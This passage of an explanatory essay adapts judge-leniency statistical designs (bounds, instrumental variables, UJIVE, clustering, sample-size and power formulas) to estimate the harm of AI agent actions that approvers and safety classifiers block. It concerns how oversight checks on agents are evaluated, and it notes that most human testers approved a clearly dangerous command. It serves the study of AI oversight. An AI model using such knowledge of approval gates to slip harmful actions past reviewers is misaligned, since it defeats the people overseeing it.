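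The limits can also be used to check more complicated estimates. Arnold and colleagues fitted a model in which judges differ in both strictness and skill, and it gave an average risk of 39.1% for white defendants. That is above the 37.7% limit from judges who release 90%, which already assumes that every defendant they jailed would have committed misconduct. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but an analyst who found the same thing in agent logs should trust the limit over the model.

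### When some harms are much worse than others

If every harm counts as one, the limits stay narrow because 100 blocked actions can add at most 100 harms, but the amount of damage those actions could do has no maximum.

Suppose a serious harm is as bad as 100 minor ones, and that one of A's 25 harms was serious, along with two of B's 60 and four of F's 90. Measured in minor harms, the losses are then 124 for A, 258 for B and 486 for F. If the 100 actions that F blocked were all harmless, the total at full approval would stay at 486. If they would all have caused serious harm, it would be 10,486. If they resembled the actions that F approved and B blocked, the total would be 600, but if ten would have caused serious harm and the rest none, it would be 1,486.

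Arnold and colleagues explain in the appendix how to extend their framework to outcomes with several levels by estimating the probability of each level separately. A company could do this for minor, serious and catastrophic harms. But trends estimated from rare outcomes are unstable. When the researchers counted only new arrests for violent crime, they estimated that discrimination accounted for 6.8 percentage points of the release gap, with a standard error of 14.1 points. For all misconduct, the standard error was 0.6 points.

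Splitting cases by seriousness can also make the estimates less precise. The standard errors of average risk were below one percentage point for misdemeanors, but for felonies they were 6 points for white defendants and 11 for Black defendants. Felonies were less common in the data and judges released fewer of those defendants, so the felony estimates relied on less evidence and had to extrapolate further.

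For the worst harms, extrapolation may not work at all. If no approver has ever let through an action that caused a catastrophe, the count of catastrophes is zero at every level of leniency, and a line or curve fitted to those zeros gives zero at full approval. The estimate would be the same whether approvers had blocked 50 catastrophic actions or agents had never proposed one.

### Treating agreement as evidence of harm

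Another option is to treat agreement among approvers as a label, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests for training data. To find agreement, a developer trains a model to predict the approvers' decisions from each case's recorded features. If the predicted chance of observing an outcome is below a small threshold, the developer uses the approvers' decision as the label. For other cases, the developer uses real outcomes.

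The paper tested this with a threshold of 5% on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and only investigated calls have data on whether the child later moved out of the home. The added labels didn't change overall accuracy on the real data, probably because there were few calls that staff were nearly certain to dismiss. The labels helped a lot in a partly simulated version, but the researchers had set its outcomes so that the confident dismissals were correct. The simulation therefore shows that a model can learn from experts who are right, but it doesn't test whether the experts are right.

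*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method that handles cases only one expert has seen. It estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction for a case. A confident prediction is treated as a sign of agreement only if it draws on the decisions of many experts, rather than mostly on those of one or two. This also helps when experts receive different kinds of cases, as agent approvers usually do.

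Expert labels can capture harm that the recorded outcome misses. Hotline staff worry about many risks that never lead to a child leaving home, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their method identified such cases more precisely. An agent's approver might likewise block an upload because it would breach a customer's contract, a harm that a log of deleted files and failed services would not record.

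De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the observed data alone can't show whether experts agree because they are right or because they share mistakes or biases. They propose checking whether the inferred decisions treat demographic groups differently, but say this check is not conclusive.

The bail figures allow a rough estimate of how often such labels would be wrong. When a judge releases 90% of defendants, the 10% jailed should be close to the group that almost every judge would jail. Subtracting the observed misconduct from the estimated average risk suggests that between 42% and 87% of these jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, depending on the racial group and the method of extrapolation. Labeling all of them as future offenders would therefore be wrong for between 13% and 58% of them.

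Agreement among agent approvers may be even weaker evidence, because they often don't judge independently. Two classifiers built on the same language model with similar instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. A fixed rule produces perfect agreement without anyone judging the individual action. Nuro, for example, blocks every recursive delete, including those that would only clear a temporary folder. The 2018 paper similarly suggests that all judges would jail defendants who are legally ineligible for bail, but that agreement reflects the law rather than a prediction about each defendant.

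Human approvers, by contrast, rarely agree to block anything. Most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. A developer who labeled only the kinds of commands that people block at least 95% of the time would probably find very few.

In the invented example, labeling all 100 of F's blocked actions as harmful gives the upper limit of 190 harms, while the trend from B to F suggests 105. A company could narrow that gap by running a random sample of the 100 on disposable copies of the projects, where they can do no real damage.

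## How much data is needed when harm is rare?

The examples so far treated each approver's number of harms as exact, but in a real log that number depends partly on chance. If approver B reviewed another 10,000 actions of the same kind, B might let through 50 or 70 harms instead of 60, which would change the estimated harm rate of marginal actions.

### The margin of error with two approvers

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. If each approver receives n actions, the standard error of the two-approver estimate is approximately

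standard error = √{[H(A)(1 − H(A)) + H(B)(1 − H(B))] / n} / [p(B) − p(A)].

In the original example, n is 10,000, H is 0.25% for A and 0.60% for B, and the gap in leniency is 7 points. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around the 5% estimate runs from about 2.4% to 7.6%. The company can be fairly sure that marginal actions are riskier than the ones A allows, but the harmful share of them could be anywhere from one in 42 to one in 13.

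When harm is rare, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

standard error ≈ √(total harms under both approvers) / (extra actions B allows) = √85 / 700 = 1.3%.

About 50 of those 85 harms come from actions that both approvers would allow. They cancel on average but still add noise.

Now suppose the harm rates are 0.60% and 0.55% and the approvers' leniency differs by only one point. The estimate is again 5%. To get a standard error of 2.5 points, the company needs

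n ≈ [H(A) + H(B)] / (standard error × gap)² = 0.0115 / (0.025 × 0.01)² = 184,000

actions per approver. With a 7-point gap and the original harm rates, about 2,800 each would be enough. The gap enters the formula squared, so halving it quadruples the sample. The 184,000 also counts only actions that reach an approver. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 7.2% of actions went to review, and at that rate the company would need about 5 million proposed actions to fill both groups.

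Even then, the interval would run from 0.1% to 9.9%. If the true rate were 5%, the study would have only about a 52% chance of finding a rate significantly above zero. Raising that chance, called the study's power, to the usual 80% would take about 361,000 actions per approver.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use doctors' prescribing habits as an instrument. Walker, Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Power calculator for instrumental variable analysis in pharmacoepidemiology*, calculate the power to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. With 30,000 patients, the power is 10% if the instrument changes a patient's chance of getting the drug by about 6 percentage points, and 74% if it changes that chance by 25 points. Their formula is for continuous outcomes, so it doesn't suit a yes-or-no measure of harm. Burgess (2014), in *Sample size and power calculations in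 Mendelian randomization*, provides formulas for yes-or-no outcomes in studies that use genetic variants as instruments.

### What the formula ignores

The formula treats the gap in leniency as known, although it is estimated from the same logs. *Model-assisted complier average treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments with non-compliance* (2021) includes a version that allows for noise in the gap. Allowing for this noise raises the standard error in the original example only from 1.31 to 1.33 points, but it matters more when the gap is small. According to *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016), sample-size calculations that treat the gap as fixed can be badly wrong, partly because errors in the gap and in the outcome difference are usually correlated.

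If the gap could plausibly be near zero, even the better formula can fail, because a ratio with a denominator near zero produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a test that avoids the division. The analyst picks a possible harm rate h and calculates, for each approver,

harms − h × actions allowed.

If h is right, the two results should match apart from chance. For h = 1%, the results are 60 − 97 = −37 for B and 25 − 90 = −65 for A. The difference of 28 is about three times its standard error of 9, so the analyst rejects 1%. For h = 3%, the difference is 14, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval consists of the values of h that the analyst does not reject. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that the usual standard errors are misleading only if the gap is weak and the errors in the ratio's numerator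 and denominator are very highly correlated.

The formula also needs enough harms for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. Suppose only serious harms count, and A let through one while B let through two. The estimate is 1 / 700, or 0.14%, with a standard error of 0.25 points. The usual confidence interval would include negative harm rates, so an analyst should use exact probabilities for the counts instead, but would still learn little from so few harms.

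More data reduces only random error. In the earlier example where A's slow answers made some shared actions harmful, a larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate of 2.4%.

### Many approvers with few actions each

Two classifiers can each review thousands of actions a day, but a company studying its users might have 5,000 people who each answer 20 prompts. Two-stage least squares is the usual way to combine data from many approvers. The first stage uses each approver's approval rate to predict whether an action runs, and the second relates harm to that prediction.

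Each action's own decision counts toward its approver's approval rate, which biases the estimate. Suppose all 5,000 users are equally strict. Some will still have allowed 20 of 20 actions and others 17 of 20, because they received different actions. The first group will have slightly more harms because more of its actions ran. Two-stage least squares would treat the gap in approval rates as a real difference in leniency and reproduce the naive comparison between allowed and blocked actions. Since blocked actions cause no harm, that comparison gives the harm rate among allowed actions, which the method was supposed to improve on.

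The size of the bias depends on the first-stage F statistic, which measures how much approval rates differ relative to the differences that chance alone would produce. If approvers don't really differ, its expected value is about 1. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ naive bias / expected F.

The common advice to look for an F above 10 comes from this, since the bias is then below about a tenth of the naive bias. The rule assumes that unexplained variation is the same size for all actions, so it is only a rough guide when harm is rare.

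Suppose approvers allow 95% of actions on average, and their true leniency has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The expected F is then roughly 1 + n × 0.02² / (0.95 × 0.05), where n is the number of actions per approver. Suppose also that the true marginal harm rate is 5% and the harm rate among allowed actions is 0.5%.

| Actions per approver | Expected F | Naive bias remaining | Average estimate |
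|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.17 | 86% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 54% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 11% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 85 | 1% | 4.9% |

Adding more users with 20 prompts each doesn't raise F, which depends on the number of actions per user. It makes matters worse in one way, by narrowing the confidence interval around 1.1%.

### Leaving out the action's own decision

As in balance tests, this can be fixed by measuring an approver's leniency for each action from the other actions they reviewed. If an approver allowed 18 of 20 actions, their leniency is 17/19, or 89%, for each allowed action and 18/19, or 95%, for each blocked one.

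This becomes harder when the analyst compares reviewers only within the same shift or team. An older method, the jackknife instrumental variable estimator (JIVE), leaves the action out of the reviewer's rate but then subtracts the shift's average, which includes that action. Allowing an action therefore makes its reviewer look slightly stricter than the others, and JIVE's bias usually runs in the opposite direction from that of two-stage least squares. Under Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' formula, with 200 reviewers, 50 shifts and an expected F of 2, JIVE's bias would be two-thirds as large.

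They recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variable estimator (UJIVE), which Michal Kolesár proposed in 2013. For each action, it estimates how lenient the approver is relative to others in the same shift, leaving that action out of the entire calculation. Software can do this without running a separate regression for every action. UJIVE remains approximately unbiased even when F is small, provided enough approvers truly differ in leniency.

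The patent data show how much the choice of method matters. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalyzed the study by Farre-Mensa and colleagues, comparing several methods on the same 32,514 applications. The figures below are effects on the chance of a later event, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Method | Startup applies for another patent | Startup gets another patent approved |
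|---|---|---|
| UJIVE | 17.3 (5.5) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| Two-stage least squares | 23.2 (1.6) | 24.0 (1.4) |
| Naive comparison | 23.4 (0.6) | 22.3 (0.5) |

For later applications, two-stage least squares gives almost the same estimate as the naive comparison. Its standard errors are three to four times smaller than UJIVE's, because noise in the approval rates makes examiners appear to differ more than they do. An analyst who relied on those standard errors would report an effect between 20 and 26 points, while the UJIVE interval runs from about 7 to 28. UJIVE still supports the main conclusion that getting a patent increased later patenting.

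The reanalysis covered thousands of applications, and 40% of the startups had the outcome being studied. A company with 32,514 prompts and a harm rate of 0.5% would have only about 160 harms, spread over all its users.

### Clustering by what was assigned

All the standard errors for approvers A and B assume that each action was assigned separately. If a company assigns whole sessions to approvers, it has fewer independent observations than actions. An agent that mistakes a production server for a test server may cause five harms in one session, and all five will count toward the total for the approver assigned to that session.

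Suppose each session contains 20 actions, and unexplained harm is correlated at 0.1 between actions in the same session. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7. The 5% estimate then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and an interval from 0.6% to 9.4%.

The usual correction is to cluster the standard errors, treating each group of related actions as one observation. As with on-call rotations, the group should be whatever unit the company assigned, such as a session or a shift. If software assigned every action independently, clustering is unnecessary even when harms occur in bunches, because the actions in a bunch are equally likely to go to either approver.

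This reasoning never justifies clustering by approver, although studies of judges often cluster by judge. Ligtenberg and Woutersen (2024), in *Multidimensional clustering in judge designs*, reviewed 65 studies and found that 30 did so in their main analysis. With approvers A and B, clustering by approver would leave two clusters, too few to estimate uncertainty.

Clustering also affects the estimate itself. Leaving out one action doesn't remove the bias if the reviewer's record still contains 19 related actions from the same session. The analyst has to leave out the whole session, so each reviewer needs several sessions.

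The right approach is less clear when actions are related in more than one way, for example because several sessions work on one project. Ligtenberg and Woutersen show that leaving out only one kind of group can leave some of the bias, and they propose an estimator that removes the bias from both kinds. When they reanalyzed two published studies, one estimated effect became slightly larger and the other smaller. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues would choose the grouping based on the assignment process, but note that nobody has formally extended the argument to designs with many examiners. A company that assigns whole projects to approvers can avoid the question by using projects as the groups for both clustering and leaving out.

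### Getting more precision from the same number of actions

A company that can't collect more actions can change the comparison. Rows 1, 2, 3 and 6 below use the earlier examples. The split between deletions and other actions is invented. In every row, each approver reviewed 10,000 actions in total.

| Comparison | Extra actions allowed | Extra harms | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
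| A and B | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| A and F | 900 | 65 | 7.2% | 1.2 |
| E and B | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| A and B, deletions only | 280 | 20 | 7.1% | 2.3 |
| A and B, all other actions | 420 | 15 | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| A and B, serious harms only | 700 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| A and B, with A replayed on B's log | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 0.8 |

**Wider gaps in strictness.** Comparing A with F gives a precise estimate, but it averages over actions with very different risks. A company deciding whether to move from E to B needs the estimate in the third row, where the interval runs from zero to 20%. Comparing different kinds of approvers, such as a person and a classifier, is often the easiest way to get a wide gap, but these approvers are more likely to rank actions differently or to affect harm in other ways. Using two distant thresholds on one classifier avoids the ranking problem, but the company has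 to be willing to use the looser one.

**Pooling similar actions.** The first row pools deletions with all other actions, which gives a more precise estimate than either group alone. The two groups' estimates differ by 3.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is 2.8, so the data can't show whether deletions are more dangerous. If they are, the pooled 5% is too low for deletions and too high for the rest. An analyst should decide which actions to group before seeing the harms, because grouping them afterwards can make chance differences look real.

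The analyst can drop some actions from the comparison. If both approvers allow every file edit, no edits are marginal, but any harms they cause add noise. Removing 20 such harms from each log would cut the standard error from 1.3 to 1.0 points without changing which actions are marginal. This is valid only if the analyst selects actions by type, not by what happened to them.

Adjusting for recorded characteristics can explain some of the variation in harm, for example if production work is riskier than other work. This poses little risk to validity if the characteristics were fixed before the approver's decision, but it may not make the estimate more precise. In the patent reanalysis, such adjustments generally didn't reduce the standard errors, because they also made the measure of leniency noisier.

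If A, the stricter approver, is a classifier, running it on B's log identifies the 700 marginal actions directly, so harms from actions both approve no longer add noise. In the example with a one-point gap, a standard error of 2.5 points would take 76 marginal actions, or about 7,600 actions reviewed by B, instead of 184,000 for each approver. This is by far the largest gain, but it requires stored inputs and, in long sessions, works only up to the first action on which A and B disagree.

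**Graded severity** scores each action's harm from 0 to 10, which captures information that a yes-or-no measure discards, such as damage that took a minute to repair. It helps most when minor damage is common and follows the same pattern as serious damage. But the result is an average severity, so the company has to decide how many minor problems are as bad as one lost database. With the earlier weighting of 100 minor harms to one serious harm, a few events account for most of the total, and the estimate becomes less precise. B's extra loss is then 0.19 minor harms per marginal action, with a standard error of 0.25.

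A model that grades every action can also produce many false alarms. If it wrongly reports harm for 1% of harmless allowed actions, it will add about 90 false harms to A's log and 96 to B's. The estimate rises only to about 6%, but its standard error grows from 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Having a person check every reported harm would remove most of the false ones.

A company could count more frequent events that often precede harm, such as an agent changing a live service without a backup. Suppose 250 of A's actions and 600 of B's lead to such an event. The 350 extra events imply that half the marginal actions lead to one, with a standard error of about 4 points. If one event in ten ends in harm, the marginal actions have a harm rate of 5%, with a standard error of only 0.4 points.

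That precision depends on the one-in-ten figure being correct for marginal actions. If it comes from all allowed actions, and the events that marginal actions cause are twice as likely to end in harm, the true rate is 10%. The precursor must also be an event that happens when the action runs, because a feature of the command itself, such as a delete instruction, would show only what kinds of actions are marginal.

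A company should choose its outcome measure before looking at the results, because trying many measures makes it more likely that one will show a significant result by chance, as with running many balance tests.
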